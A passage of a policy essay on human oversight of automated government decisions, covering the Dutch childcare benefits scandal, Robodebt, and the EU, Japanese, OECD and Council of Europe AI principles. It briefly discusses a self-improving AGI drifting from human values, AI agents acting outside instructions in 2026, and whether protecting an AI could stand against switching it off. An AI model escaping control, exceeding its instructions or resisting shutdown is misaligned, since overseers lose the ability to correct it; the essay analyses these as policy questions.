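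De Vries argued that staff who had only a number could not treat people differently on the basis of other characteristics. This is partly right, because an official who does not know the score cannot defer to it, which removes one route to automation bias. But she also cannot resolve the problem that produced the score. Suppose the model flags a mother because her nursery is 25 kilometres from home. If the official knew this, she could telephone and learn that the nursery is next to the mother's office. Without that information, she has to check the whole claim and ask for documents. According to Amnesty International, parents who asked what was wrong or missing often received no answer.

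Amnesty International says payments were suspended as soon as a parent was selected. The ministry says only that new claimants could wait up to several months for their first payment, and that existing claimants kept the old amount but did not receive any increase they had asked for. Even by the ministry's account, a parent could get into financial trouble before anyone had found an error. The ministry also admitted that it sometimes cut benefits wrongly because its own staff had not registered documents properly.

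### How a missing signature became a debt of thousands

The worst damage came after the review. The tax authority could reclaim all the money a parent had received and stop all future payments if she had not signed the nursery contract, or had paid her share of the costs late or only in part.

Suppose a single mother in the Netherlands has a childcare bill of €12,500 for the year. The state pays €12,000 and she owes the other €500, but she pays only €400. A proportionate response would be to ask her for about €100, but under the all-or-nothing approach she has to repay the full €12,000. Until October 2019, going to court would not have helped her much, because the country's highest administrative court accepted this reading of the law.

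An official reviewing her file could also label her a fraudster, however small the error. If the official did so and she had received more than €10,000 in a year or owed more than €3,000, the tax authority automatically recorded "deliberate intent or gross negligence" without checking for either. Parents with that finding on record could not repay in instalments. Poor families received the largest benefits, so they crossed both thresholds most easily, and they were the least able to repay everything at once.

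Amnesty International reports that the Dutch tax authority had to show that it recovered enough money from alleged fraudsters to cover the cost of its fraud detection. This gave officials a reason to keep pursuing large recoveries, whether or not the accusations were correct.

By mid-2021, 42,000 parents and carers had come forward as victims, and nobody knew the full number. Some families lost their homes or jobs, and some couples separated. According to a later letter to the Tweede Kamer, officials manually handled claims from about 79,000 people after the model had selected them between 2014 and 2019. The number of victims may differ, because a review could end without a demand for money and the tax authority also found people to investigate without the model. In one case, a fraud alert about 120 to 150 people with Ghanaian nationality led officials to investigate all 6,047 Ghanaian applicants.

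A parliamentary committee concluded in December 2020 that the injustice was unprecedented. The whole cabinet resigned the following month.

In its *Besluit tot boeteoplegging* (2021), the Dutch data-protection authority, the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, fined the finance minister €2.75 million for three unlawful practices involving nationality data. The tax authority had kept records of Dutch citizens' second nationalities when it did not need them, had used nationality in the risk model, and had used it to search for organised fraud. The regulator also found the last two practices discriminatory because they had no objective justification. The minister accepted the findings.

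In April 2022 the regulator added a €3.7 million fine over a blacklist of suspected fraudsters. The list covered taxes as well as benefits, and WTOP's *Record fine for Dutch tax office over personal data list* (2022) reports that 270,000 people were on it. An internal investigation had found that the tax office told staff to treat nationality and appearance as signs of possible fraud. Fines like these are unlikely to deter anyone. A lawyer at Pinsent Masons pointed out that the money returns to the government budget that funds the tax authority.

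### Did the algorithms escape control?

In *Xenophobic Machines*, Amnesty International calls the model a small part of the Dutch affair and spends many pages on the officials around it. That title and the name "Robodebt" nevertheless encourage people to see both affairs as cases of machines that escaped the control of the people in charge.

Robodebt was plainly under human control. Its central calculation was a division by 26, which anyone in the department could have done on paper and checked against a casual worker's payslips to see the problem. The software did what its designers intended, ministers could stop it at any time, and officials hid its legal defects from people who might have made them stop. In RMIT's *Robodebt Royal Commission final report is handed down*, the economist Nataliya Ilyushina compares the scheme to giving a job to an underqualified employee, and blames a lack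 of human judgement about what the machine could do. If anything, this is too kind, because poor judgement does not explain why anyone would conceal legal advice.

In the Dutch case, the people in charge had lost some of their understanding of the model. Its weights changed as staff fed in new examples, so no person had chosen them directly. The ministry told the Tweede Kamer in December 2021 that it could not say how much any one feature had affected the risk score over the years, because the features interacted so much. Amnesty International warns that nobody may understand how a particular decision came about in a self-learning system, and it wants governments to ban such systems for public decisions that affect people's rights.

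Staff could still direct the model and switch it off. They chose its features, decided each month how many cases to review, and took citizenship out when that feature stopped being useful. They stopped running the model in November 2019 because they needed the reviewers to deal with a growing backlog of objections and complaints.

The model's pattern of selection was not especially hard to find either. When officials examined the 1,000 highest childcare scores in late 2019, they found too many city dwellers, foreigners, single parents and families with incomes below €20,000. They could have made the same list in 2014. The ministry conceded that over the years it had evaluated the model's technical performance and financial yield, but had not thought enough about its purpose or its overall results. A deputy national ombudsman had questioned the citizenship feature as early as 2013. After the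 tax authority explained it, he concluded that the rules were not discriminatory in design but could be in practice, which should have been a reason to check how they were working.

The ministry gave inconsistent accounts of why staff had included citizenship. In November 2021 it told parliament that they had done so because of a recent fraud by Bulgarian gangs, and because foreigners seemed to make more mistakes on the forms. In June 2022 it said that nobody could establish the reason because staff had not recorded their choices, a record-keeping failure that had nothing to do with machine learning.

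One way to weigh the two explanations is to imagine changing one part of a system at a time. If Dutch officials had chosen files by lottery instead of using the model, but kept the all-or-nothing rule, a parent who underpaid by €100 would still have owed €12,000. Foreign parents would not have faced extra reviews because of the model, which matters, though officials could still have searched for Ghanaians by hand. If officials had kept the model but abolished the rule, foreigners would still have faced discriminatory checks and delays, but a small error would have led to a small repayment. The rule, which people wrote and enforced, did more of the damage than the model.

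If the Australian government had hired clerks to do the averaging and told them to divide by 26, they would not have protected anyone, and Jess would still have received a false demand for A$4,550. IDM's *Robodebt report highlights automation risk* quotes a lawyer, Raymond Sun, who sums up the commission's message as "There should have been a human in the loop". That is right only if the human can ask for payslips and drop the case. Dutch parents were wrongly accused even though there was a human in the loop throughout.

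The technology still made a difference. In Australia, sending 20,000 notices a week by hand would have required a large and expensive workforce, and some of those clerks would have complained, leaked documents or started making exceptions. Automation made an unlawful policy cheap enough to apply to hundreds of thousands of people. In the Netherlands, the model made discrimination difficult to notice from inside the tax authority. An official who handles one file at a time can follow every rule and never discover that the model is more likely to select foreigners. Discovering this requires looking at the selections as a group, which the tax authority did not do properly for six years.

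The remedy also depends on which explanation is right. If the algorithm escaped human oversight, the obvious remedy is better technical controls, and the officials who ignored the lawyers and the ombudsman can present themselves as its victims. If the institution failed, it needs lawyers whom managers cannot ignore, and appeal rulings that bind the agency in similar cases. The evidence from both countries mostly supports the second explanation, though the remedy should also include regular audits of how the software affects different groups of people.

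### What the two governments changed

The Dutch tax authority permanently shut down its risk model in July 2020 because the model did not meet the GDPR's requirements. The authority had not properly described the model's privacy risks in an impact assessment. Management did not approve that assessment until March 2021.

The government then produced tools for officials, including an assessment framework for algorithms, a human rights impact assessment and a guide to non-discriminatory AI. Amnesty International welcomed the direction but objected that all of them were voluntary. It wanted a binding assessment before and during use, and a public register of government algorithms. The government opened a register in December 2022, which is useful if the entries are detailed enough. For example, an entry that listed "Dutch citizenship: yes/no" among a model's inputs would have given journalists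 and lawyers something to ask about years before the scandal broke.

The Netherlands kept risk scoring. De Vries told parliament in 2022 that it was still needed to decide who should get extra checks or extra help, but that officials must be able to justify the distinctions they make. The government promised each victim at least €30,000, but the procedure was so complicated that by 2021 some already faced a wait of several years.

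In Australia, the Royal Commission asked the government to consider a single legal framework for automated decisions. Agencies would have to tell people when they use automation, explain it in plain language and offer a clear route to a review. They would also have to make their rules and algorithms available to independent experts. Robodebt estimated fortnightly income by dividing annual income by 26, and publishing that rule would have exposed the flaw almost immediately. A public body would also have the power to audit the systems for fairness and bias.

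The government replaced the appeals tribunal in 2024 and brought back the Administrative Review Council, an advisory body on government decision-making that the commission wanted restored. In *Access to Welfare Justice after the Robodebt Royal Commission*, Terry Carney, a law professor who had ruled against averaging as a tribunal member in 2017, finds that the reforms made and planned since the commission give individuals better protection and have some promise, so far untested, against large-scale harm. He thinks they do little about the more powerful structural causes. A right of review would help Jess once the demand arrived, but it would not stop a minister who wanted A$1.5 billion in savings from approving a similar scheme.

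## The European Union's 2019 guidelines for trustworthy AI

The EU's expert group presented its *Ethics guidelines for trustworthy AI* on 8 April 2019, while Robodebt and the Dutch risk model were still in use. The European Commission had set up the group in 2018 to write ethics guidelines and then recommend policies and investments. The guidelines were voluntary, but EU legislators later included several of their requirements in the AI Act.

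The group had 52 members. In slides for a European Parliament event, Metzinger (2019), a philosopher in the group, counted 23 members from companies, 19 from universities and ten from civil society, and noted that only four were philosophers. In *No red lines*, an article published in English by the research and advocacy group AlgorithmWatch, Klöver and Fanta counted 26 from industry, half the group, because they included lobbying associations.

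The High-Level Expert Group on Artificial Intelligence published a first version, *Draft Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI*, on 18 December 2018. The public had until 1 February to comment and sent more than 500 responses. The experts delivered a revised text in March, so they had less than two months to read the comments and settle their own disagreements, some of them serious.

### From fundamental rights to a checklist

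The guidelines start with the fundamental rights in the EU's treaties and Charter, such as dignity, freedom and equality. They derive four ethical principles from these rights: respect for human autonomy, prevention of harm, fairness, and explicability, which means that people can find out how a system works and who is responsible for it. The guidelines then turn the principles into seven requirements for AI systems, and the requirements into a list of questions for the people who build or use the systems.

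In the draft, the experts used dignity to illustrate the first steps. If every person has inherent worth, people should be free to make choices about their own lives, which is the principle of autonomy. People need to know what they are agreeing to in order to choose freely, so developers should ask for informed consent. In the final version, autonomy also leads to the requirement of human agency and oversight. One question under that requirement is whether the system has a stop button or another way to abort an operation safely.

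The guidelines are more useful than most ethics codes of the time, many of which stopped at principles. Klöver and Fanta, who are otherwise critical, call the document remarkably concrete. Under the guidelines, for example, developers should assess a system's effects on fundamental rights before building it, and people should be able to demand an explanation when a system has a major effect on their lives.

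But the principles can conflict, and the experts did not rank them. For example, explicability favours a lending model simple enough to explain to any customer, but a more complex model might wrongly refuse fewer people and so prevent more harm. The experts wrote in the draft that there was "no set way" to deal with such trade-offs. The European Commission asked for a "rational and methodological" approach and a record of the choice. Two lenders could therefore make opposite choices, write down their reasons and both claim to have followed the guidelines.

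The checklist went through a trial from June to December 2019, in which organisations could answer a survey, give interviews or send in examples. The High-Level Expert Group on AI published the final version, the Assessment List for Trustworthy AI, in July 2020. It is a self-assessment, so the organisation that wants to use a system also judges whether it is good enough. A company can learn a lot by answering the questions carefully, but it can also complete the list quickly with little thought.

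### Three ways to keep people in control

The first of the seven requirements, human agency and oversight, has two parts. Agency means that the people a system affects should be able to make informed choices about it. On this point the guidelines cite the GDPR right not to be subject to solely automated decisions. Oversight concerns the people who run the system, and the guidelines describe three models for it.

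A human in the loop can intervene in every decision the system makes. A human on the loop can intervene in the design and monitor the system as it runs. A human in command oversees the system's whole activity, including its wider effects on society, and decides whether, when and how to use it. The experts acknowledged that the in-the-loop model is often neither possible nor desirable, since some systems make far more decisions than anyone could review.

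The models can be combined. Suppose a hospital uses software to look for breast cancer in 20,000 scans a year. If a radiologist reads every scan and accepts or rejects the software's suggestion, she is in the loop. If the software clears the 12,000 scans that look least likely to show cancer by itself, while staff track how many cancers it misses and adjust the threshold, they are on the loop for those scans. If the hospital's managers decide not to use the software for women under 40, because its developers had too few scans from that age group, they are in command.

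In the European Commission's summary of the guidelines, a system that people are less able to oversee needs more testing and stricter governance than an otherwise comparable one.

While a radiologist at the hospital reads every scan, she may catch a cancer that the software misses. Once the software clears 12,000 scans alone, nobody will have that chance, so the hospital needs better evidence of the software's accuracy beforehand. The hospital might accept one missed cancer in 2,000 cleared scans but not one in 1,000. A trial with 1,000 cleared scans would then produce, on average, one missed cancer at the unacceptable rate and half of one at the acceptable rate, a difference that chance could easily hide. With 20,000 cleared scans, the averages would be 20 and ten, which the hospital could tell apart, although it would have to follow the women for a year or more to find the missed cancers.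 Removing the radiologist's check might therefore require a trial twenty times as large.

An online bookshop's recommendation software has even less oversight than this. It may make a million suggestions a day, too many for employees to approve individually. The rule does not require more testing for the bookshop than for the hospital, because it applies only "all other things being equal", which includes the possible harm. The Commission addressed differences in harm separately, writing that an unsuitable book is "much less perilous" than a misdiagnosed cancer, so book recommendations could have less stringent supervision. It is probably enough for the bookshop's staff to set the software's objective, read the complaints and be able to switch it off in the children's section.

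However, the harm depends on the use as well as the type of product. If customers who buy books about chemotherapy also click on books about curing tumours with diet, and the bookshop's software starts to promote these to cancer patients, its recommendations become a medical risk. Somebody has to be watching to notice when a harmless use becomes dangerous, which is a good argument for keeping people on the loop even when the stakes look low.

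The rule also sets no minimum level of human oversight. Developers should compensate for weak oversight with more testing, but the rule doesn't specify how much, or state that some decisions need a person however good the tests are. The Dutch tax authority could have tested its model's accuracy thoroughly without officials knowing why the model had selected a family.

### What changed between the draft and the final text

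The draft divided trustworthy AI into two components: "ethical purpose", which covered rights, regulation and values, and technical robustness. The final text has three, because the experts separated law from ethics. The separation is sensible, since a system can comply with every law and still treat people badly. But the guidelines give detailed advice only on ethics and robustness, on the assumption that the system is lawful. The main defect of Australia's Robodebt scheme was that it was unlawful, so an official who consulted the guidelines would have found little advice on that problem.

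The draft also had five principles, which the experts took from AI4People, a project led by the philosopher Luciano Floridi, a member of the group. The final version kept four of them under slightly different names and dropped beneficence, or "do good".

The definition of "human-centric" changed in the same direction. In the draft's glossary, the goal of human-centric AI was to increase citizens' well-being. The experts replaced this with the definition based on fundamental rights, but the Commission kept well-being in its own policy paper, Communication COM(2019) 168, so the EU published both meanings on the same day.

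The ten requirements became seven, mostly through mergers:

| Draft, December 2018 | Final text, April 2019 |
|---|---|
| Governance of AI autonomy (human oversight); respect for human autonomy | Human agency and oversight |
| Robustness; safety | Technical robustness and safety |
| Respect for privacy; data governance | Privacy and data governance |
| Transparency | Transparency |
| Design for all; non-discrimination | Diversity, non-discrimination and fairness |
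| No separate requirement | Societal and environmental well-being |
| Accountability | Accountability |

The merger in the top row matters most for the worry about control. It combined "governance of AI autonomy", which was about the machine's freedom to act, with "respect for human autonomy", which was about the person's. The draft required more testing and stricter governance the more autonomy a system had. The final text bases this requirement on how much oversight people can exercise instead.

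The two rules lead to different results for Robodebt. Its software only did simple arithmetic, so it had almost no autonomy. It would have been at the bottom of the draft's five-level scale of autonomy, and the draft's rule would have required little testing. But hardly anyone checked the scheme's notices, so the final rule would have required a great deal. The final version is better for simple software used on a large scale.

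In some ways, the draft was better suited to more capable systems. At level four of its scale, a system receives goals and chooses its own actions or plans, which fairly describes an AI agent. The experts also wrote that systems must "continue to behave as intended when feedback signals become sparser", meaning that they should still work properly when people correct them less often. The final guidelines include neither the scale nor this sentence. A developer whose agent plans its own work while an employee watches a screen could argue that oversight is high and extra testing unnecessary, whether or not the employee can follow what the agent is doing.

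### The disputed passage on long-term risks

The draft's most controversial page covered AI that did not exist yet: artificial consciousness, machines that make their own moral judgements, and artificial general intelligence (AGI, meaning AI with broad rather than specialised abilities) that improves itself without supervision. The experts admitted that they had not agreed and asked the public for its views.

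A footnote explained the worry about self-improvement, the only one of the group's concerns in which people could do everything right at the start and still lose control. An AGI might develop a more powerful successor, which might develop another. Even if the original designers had carefully built human values into the first system, nothing would ensure that those values survived each round, and the result "might lose alignment with human values".

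The experts included the passage because they thought such scenarios could cause very great harm, though they called them speculative and accepted that their probability might be very low. They concluded that it was worth spending resources on reducing the uncertainty.

Other members thought the passage went too far. According to Klöver and Fanta, Floridi and the AI ethicist Virginia Dignum threatened to leave the group if the concerns stayed in. They had a reasonable case. The guidelines were for companies and public offices that wanted to use AI in 2019, and a hospital manager who read about conscious machines might have stopped taking the rest seriously. The draft also described all current AI as specialised and dependent on human engineers to specify its targets.

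Klöver and Fanta are not quite right to report that the section "disappeared completely", apart from a footnote. Section C of the final guidelines, which gives examples of opportunities and concerns, still has a short passage on longer-term concerns and calls for regular assessments of them. The footnote lists AGI, artificial consciousness and superintelligence among the possible examples and adds that many members considered them unrealistic.

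Readers of the final text learn that some experts worried about AGI, but not that a self-improving system might abandon the values its designers gave it. Cutting a page of speculation from a practical guide was defensible, but removing this explanation was a mistake, because nobody can regularly assess a concern without knowing what it is. The broader worry about losing control returned in 2026, when AI agents acted outside their instructions.

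### Protecting people and selling AI

The European Commission wanted the guidelines to protect people and also to help Europe use and sell more AI. Its strategy called for at least €20 billion of public and private investment a year over the following decade, and the Commission itself planned to contribute €1 billion a year.

The Commission called ethical AI "a win-win proposition". The experts reasoned much the same way in their draft, hoping for "responsible competitiveness" and saying that trust would speed adoption. They also assumed that AI's benefits outweigh its risks on the whole, a claim that a neutral ethics inquiry might have tried to establish.

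The motives often support each other. A hospital is more likely to buy cancer software that has passed a demanding trial, and its patients are safer with that software. Companies that sell good software also benefit when buyers can tell it from bad software. Safety standards helped manufacturers of cars and electrical goods in this way.

The goals of protecting people and increasing the uptake of AI conflict when protecting people means not using AI at all. Suppose a city wants to use face recognition to identify everyone who walks through its main square. Better data would make the system more accurate, and a public register would make it more transparent, so the project could go ahead under the label "trustworthy". But if no city should do this, there is no product left to promote. A strategy meant to increase uptake is therefore least reliable on what to forbid, which was the subject of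 the expert group's worst dispute.

### Ethics washing and the missing red lines

The group had asked Metzinger and Urs Bergmann, who developed algorithms for the online fashion retailer Zalando, to define "red lines", meaning uses of AI that Europe should never permit. Klöver and Fanta report that Metzinger and Bergmann ran several workshops and proposed red lines against research on autonomous weapons, scoring of citizens, automatic identification by face recognition, and AI systems whose nature is concealed. Industry members pressed the group to remove the term. Neither "red lines" nor "non-negotiable" appears in the final guidelines.

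Ursula Pachl, who represented the European consumer organisation BEUC, told the two journalists that Cecilia Bonefeld-Dahl had made sure of this. Bonefeld-Dahl headed DigitalEurope, a lobbying association whose members included Google, Facebook and Microsoft. She declined to comment.

Some of the softening came before the group published anything. The December draft already listed the four uses as "critical concerns" on which the group had not agreed. The draft also contradicted itself on scoring. The experts wrote in a passage on citizens' rights that governments should never subject citizens to systematic scoring. A few pages later they wrote that scoring endangers people's freedom, "especially" when governments use it disproportionately, and suggested an opt-out for limited uses, which left room for some scoring.

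Metzinger responded as soon as the guidelines came out with a newspaper article, *Ethics washing made in Europe*, in which he calls the result "a compromise of which I am not proud". His slides from March define ethics washing as organising ethical debates to delay, avoid, deter or replace regulation. Olle Häggström, a Swedish mathematician who had drafted text with Metzinger that the group left out, agreed with the charge and shares his disappointment in *The European Commission's Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI* (2019).

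The experts wrote in the text that the guidelines were not a substitute for regulation and were not meant to deter it. In DIGITALEUROPE's *AI Ethics guidelines* (2019), Bonefeld-Dahl calls the guidelines a breakthrough because they came from "a very diverse multi-stakeholder group". The group's diversity is weak evidence of quality, since a diverse group can also agree on something vague because nobody objects to it. A better defence is Metzinger's own view that the guidelines were the best in the world on the subject and an excellent first step.

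The charge that the guidelines would replace regulation was wrong, because the EU adopted a binding law five years later that bans some kinds of citizen scoring. There is some support for the charge that they would delay regulation. Klöver and Fanta report that the group broke off its discussion of laws in November 2018 because members feared that the guidelines would be late. This gave companies that opposed new rules more time, whether or not anyone planned it. The delay may also have been useful, since legislators could later use requirements that organisations had already tried out.

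The Commission did not adopt everything the experts wrote. It published a White Paper on AI in February 2020, and two ethicists from the expert group complained that it had failed to listen to its own experts, according to Tagesspiegel Background's *Europe needs more guts when it comes to AI ethics*.

A more practical objection to red lines is that developers might leave. If Europe alone forbids a use of AI, a company can develop it elsewhere, which Metzinger calls "ethics shopping" in his slides. To prevent this, he wanted a global agreement that included China and the United States. The problem affects some of his red lines more than others. Research might move abroad if Europe banned it, but a ban on scoring citizens in Europe protects them wherever the developer is based.

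### Can a machine be trustworthy?

In passages from his article reproduced in Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Expert commentary*, Metzinger also calls the guidelines' central term, trustworthy AI, "conceptual nonsense", arguing that only humans can be trustworthy or untrustworthy. On this view, people can rely on a machine but not trust it.

He also argues that good, robust AI can help an untrustworthy company or government behave unethically more effectively. Suppose a government uses accurate, secure and well-documented software to identify people who complain about it anonymously. Each improvement in the software makes these critics less safe. Calling the software trustworthy would draw attention away from the officials they have reason to fear.

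The experts had anticipated some of this. In the draft, they wrote that trust in AI includes trust in the rules that govern it and in the businesses and public bodies behind it. In the final glossary, they accepted that people do not usually speak of trusting machines, and said that trust should also cover everyone involved in building and running a system. By that standard, the government's software is not trustworthy, because the people who use it are persecuting their critics.

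This answers the conceptual objection well, and it fits the welfare cases, where the important failures were human. It answers the practical objection less well, because a checklist that organisations fill in themselves depends on their honesty. It is therefore least useful for the untrustworthy organisations that Metzinger had in mind.

Ferrario (2026), in *High-Risk AI Systems and the Problem of Identity in the European AI Act*, offers another interpretation of the term, based on the philosopher Katherine Hawley's account of trust. In her account, trusting someone to do something means believing that they have a commitment to do it and relying on them to meet it. In Ferrario's interpretation, an AI system is trustworthy for a stated use if it meets documented commitments on matters such as accuracy, fairness and explanations.

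One of Ferrario's examples is a system that sorts emergency patients by priority. When a disease outbreak hits older people hardest, the provider retrains the system overnight for about a month and adds new fairness constraints. The system's accuracy is stable and the provider insists it is still the same system, but some doctors no longer trust it. On Ferrario's account, the doctors have grounds to object because the commitments have changed. Unless the original documents provided for such changes, the hospital now has a different system, and the certificate issued for the old one is little evidence about the new one.

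This gives inspectors something to check, which the word "trustworthy" alone does not. A program cannot make a promise, so the commitments belong to the provider, and Ferrario's account therefore supports the experts' view that trust in AI is partly trust in people. He also wants a single measure that combines all the commitments and tracks them over time. This would be convenient, but a gain in speed could hide a loss in fairness, so an inspector would do better to look at each commitment separately.

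### Is "human-centric" out of date?

Most critics of the guidelines wanted them to protect humans better. Krištofík (2026), in *Posthumanistic Considerations for the Human-Centric Approach to European Regulation of Artificial Intelligence*, objects to putting humans at the centre. He argues that the expert group's work and the AI Act rest on an outdated division between human and machine, which prevents the Act from reaching its own goals. He proposes a legal framework that would also protect the environment and "non-human actors", and thinks it would protect human values more fully.

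In the draft, the experts separated humans from machines, writing that the human being has "a unique status of primacy". This division can mislead regulators. In the Dutch benefits case, a regulator who examined only the officials' decisions would have missed the discrimination in the model's selections.

But a regulator can examine both parts and still distinguish between them. Protecting the environment does not obviously require a new philosophy either. The final guidelines already include societal and environmental well-being among their seven requirements, and the European Commission wrote that developers should take account of "other sentient beings". Those words may be too weak, but a government could strengthen them with ordinary environmental or animal-protection law.

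Human oversight also depends on the distinction between human and machine. A mother whose childcare benefit has stopped needs to know which person or office must answer for it, and she cannot take a complaint to "the human and the machine together". If the "non-human actors" included AI systems, lawmakers or courts would also have to decide whether protecting a system could ever be a reason not to switch it off. Such protection could weaken the control that the guidelines were meant to secure.

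The experts cut the strongest case for looking beyond humans, a footnote in the draft warning that conscious AI, if it were possible, could suffer in large numbers and might need rights of its own. There was no evidence that any system in 2018 was conscious, so the warning had no immediate practical use. But if such a system ever existed, the definition of AI as a tool for people would be wrong about it, and the final guidelines contain no advice for that case.

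## International principles from Japan, the OECD and the Council of Europe

Japan published principles for "human-centric" AI on 29 March 2019, ten days before the EU's expert group presented its guidelines. The OECD adopted its principles on 22 May. On 9 June the G20 (2019), a group of large economies that includes China and Russia, declared its support for them. The European Commission traced the growing international interest in AI ethics to Japan, which had put the subject on the agenda of the G7, a smaller group of rich democracies, in 2016. The Commission hoped that the EU's guidelines would converge with drafts from countries such as Japan, Canada and Singapore.

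The vocabulary of these principles converged. *Comparison of AI guidelines*, a table from Japan's Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications, sets the Japanese, EU and OECD texts side by side, along with several others. But the Japanese government mainly wanted people to decide what AI is for, while the OECD came to want a way of stopping a system that misbehaves. The Council of Europe, a 46-state human-rights organisation separate from the EU, opened a treaty on AI for signature in 2024. The treaty obliges governments to have "oversight requirements" but does not specify that a human must do the overseeing.

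A hypothetical care home shows the difference. It has bed sensors and two nurses on duty at night, and software uses the sensor data to decide which rooms they should visit. The software learns to treat one resident's constant restlessness as normal and stops sending nurses to him, even on the night he is in pain.

### Japan wants people to decide what AI is for

The Cabinet Office of Japan's *Social Principles of Human-Centric AI* contains seven principles, covering human-centricity, education, privacy, security, fair competition, fairness with accountability and transparency, and innovation. They are meant to prepare the country for "Society 5.0", the government's name for a future society built around AI, robotics and connected devices. A council of 25 people from universities, research institutes, companies such as Toyota and Hitachi, and other organisations worked on the text.

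Under the human-centric principle, AI must not infringe the human rights in Japan's constitution and international standards, and it should expand people's abilities and let them pursue their own well-being. People "must judge and decide for themselves how to use" AI. Elsewhere the council wrote that even if AI can handle complex processes, humans still have to answer "What are we using AI for?" This is close to what the EU's experts called human-in-command.

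The council warned against a society in which people depend too much on AI, or in which someone uses AI to control their behaviour in the name of efficiency. It worried more about people ceasing to think for themselves than about machines disobeying them. As its main remedy, it proposed that schools teach everyone the basics of AI and data science, including how biased data can distort a result, and that working adults and the elderly have the chance to retrain.

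In the care home, the manager should therefore ask whether she bought the software to keep residents safer or to employ fewer nurses. The nurses should know that AI cannot always respond properly to rare events, as the council admitted under its security principle. A well-trained nurse might then check on the restless man anyway. But no principle requires the home to let her overrule the software's list, or to have a way to switch the software off.

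Asking what a system is for is a good habit, but it does little to protect people when those in charge have a bad answer. The Australian ministers behind Robodebt knew they were using automation to save money.

The seven principles are not binding. The council addressed them to society in general and to legislators and officials in particular. It expected developers and businesses to write and follow their own, more detailed principles. The document sets no penalties for noncompliance and creates no office to hear complaints. The council also wanted countries to share their ideas in a "non-regulatory, non-binding framework", and asked the Japanese government to reform regulations that stood in the way of AI. It expected the principles to be revised as technology and society changed. They still had an entry in the OECD's register of national AI policies, *Social Principles of Human-centric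 AI* (2025), which an analyst updated in December 2025.

### The OECD adds a way to stop the system

The OECD's expert group had more than 50 members and met four times between September 2018 and February 2019. The resulting *Recommendation of the Council on Artificial Intelligence* (2019) has five principles for everyone involved with AI and five recommendations for governments. In the preamble, the OECD calls for "a human-centric approach to trustworthy AI", but its list of definitions covers neither adjective. The OECD also hopes there to make trustworthiness something companies compete on, much as the European Commission wanted a brand of trustworthy AI.

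Human oversight appears under the principle on human rights and democratic values. Organisations that develop or use AI should put safeguards in place, "such as capacity for human agency and oversight", in a way that suits the context. The words "such as" make human oversight an example, so a company that chose a different safeguard could still claim to follow the principle.

The OECD revised its AI Principles in May 2024, partly because of generative AI. It added to the safety principle that if AI systems risk causing undue harm or "exhibit undesired behaviour", there should be mechanisms, as appropriate, to ensure that "they can be overridden, repaired, and/or decommissioned safely as needed".

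The rest of the safety principle is mostly about making systems work properly. The new sentence covers what happens when they don't, so it applies even to a developer who has tested a system carefully. Its three verbs describe different powers. A nurse who visits the restless man although he is not on the list overrides the software. A technician who corrects what it has learned about his movements repairs it. A home that gives up on the software has to decommission it safely, which might mean bringing in a third nurse before anyone turns off the sensors, because people who have come to rely on a system can get hurt when it suddenly stops.

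The sentence covers "undesired behaviour" as well as harm, so the care home need not wait until a resident has suffered before acting. This part best fits AI agents, which may do something nobody asked for long before the damage is clear. However, the OECD does not specify whose wishes count. The home's owner may be pleased that the software sends nurses to fewer rooms, while the resident's daughter is horrified.

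The sentence also doesn't specify who has to provide the mechanisms, or whether a person has to operate them. In its introduction to the Recommendation, the OECD says the change is meant to let systems be stopped "by human interaction", but the principle omits those words, so an automatic cut-off would satisfy it. That is sensible for software that trades shares in milliseconds, because a person would be far too slow. It is less reassuring if the cut-off depends on the same sensor data that misled the system it is meant to stop.

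In *Evolving with innovation*, the OECD counted 47 jurisdictions, including the EU, that had endorsed the revised principles. An OECD recommendation is a political commitment that governments are expected to do their best to meet, but it is not legally binding. A government that does nothing faces no penalty, and a company breaks no law merely by ignoring the principles. The OECD's digital policy committee must report on how the Recommendation is working by May 2029, five years after the revision, and at least every ten years after that. Its 2024 report found that governments were implementing the principles and that the principles remained relevant, but this finding deserves some caution because the same committee had proposed them.

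The OECD principles have had more effect on law than their non-binding status suggests. The OECD says that the EU, the Council of Europe, the United States and the United Nations use its definition of an AI system in their laws or guidance. The definition is the most precise part of the document, which may be why lawmakers found it the easiest part to borrow.

### How a binding treaty can consist of principles

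The EU and eleven non-European observer states, including the United States and Japan, joined the negotiations on the Council of Europe's treaty, the Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence, which is meant to protect human rights, democracy and the rule of law. Sixty-eight representatives of civil society and industry took part as observers. The treaty's preamble (Council of Europe, 2024) uses "trustworthiness" but not "human-centric". Instead, it names the values that AI threatens, such as human dignity and individual autonomy, which are easier to connect to existing law.

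A state that ratifies a treaty accepts a duty under international law, but that duty can be broad. Under Article 8 of the Convention, each state must "adopt or maintain" measures to ensure adequate requirements for transparency and oversight, suited to the context and the risk. Article 6 lets each state choose how to implement this and the other principles within its own legal system.

States have a wide choice of measures. In an explanatory report published with the treaty, the Council of Europe (2024) says that "maintain" allows a state to rely on laws it already has. The measures may also be administrative or not legally binding, such as guidance or circulars, if the state considers them appropriate to the risk. The report is not an authoritative interpretation of the treaty, but it is the best evidence of what the negotiators meant.

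A country that passes a law requiring every public office to name an official who can stop its AI systems could claim to comply with Article 8. So could a country that sends its ministries a two-page circular recommending "appropriate oversight". The treaty requires measures to reflect how severe and how likely the harm is, so the second country would have a weaker case, especially if it used AI to decide asylum claims, but someone would have to challenge it.

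The Convention is meant to ensure that states apply their existing human rights obligations when they use AI, and it creates no new rights. For example, a government that is barred from discriminating in decisions on childcare benefits is still barred when a model selects the families. The treaty makes clear that this duty covers the model's design, testing and retirement as well as its daily use.

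However, the Convention does not cover all automated government decisions. It uses the OECD's definition of AI, which covers systems that infer from their input how to produce an output. The Council of Europe contrasts these with simpler software that automatically follows rules defined only by people. The Dutch risk model fits the definition because it learned from past claims. Robodebt was one of the worst cases of automated government, but its income averaging was a fixed rule written by people. The Convention would probably not have applied to it, although ordinary human-rights law would have.

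### Private companies and national security

The Convention applies in full to public authorities and to private companies that act on their behalf. For other companies, a state only has to "address risks and impacts" in a way that fits the treaty's purpose. When it signs or ratifies, the state must declare whether it will apply the treaty's principles to these companies or take "other appropriate measures", and it can change its declaration at any time.

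The principles therefore apply if a city pays the care home to look after residents on its behalf. If families pay for the same beds and software themselves, whether the principles apply depends on the country. The Dutch Treaty Database's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence and Human Rights* reproduces the three declarations governments had made by autumn 2026. Norway will apply the principles to private companies. The EU will do so through the AI Act, and perhaps other EU laws. Ukraine chose "other appropriate measures", a phrase from the treaty, but its declaration doesn't name any.

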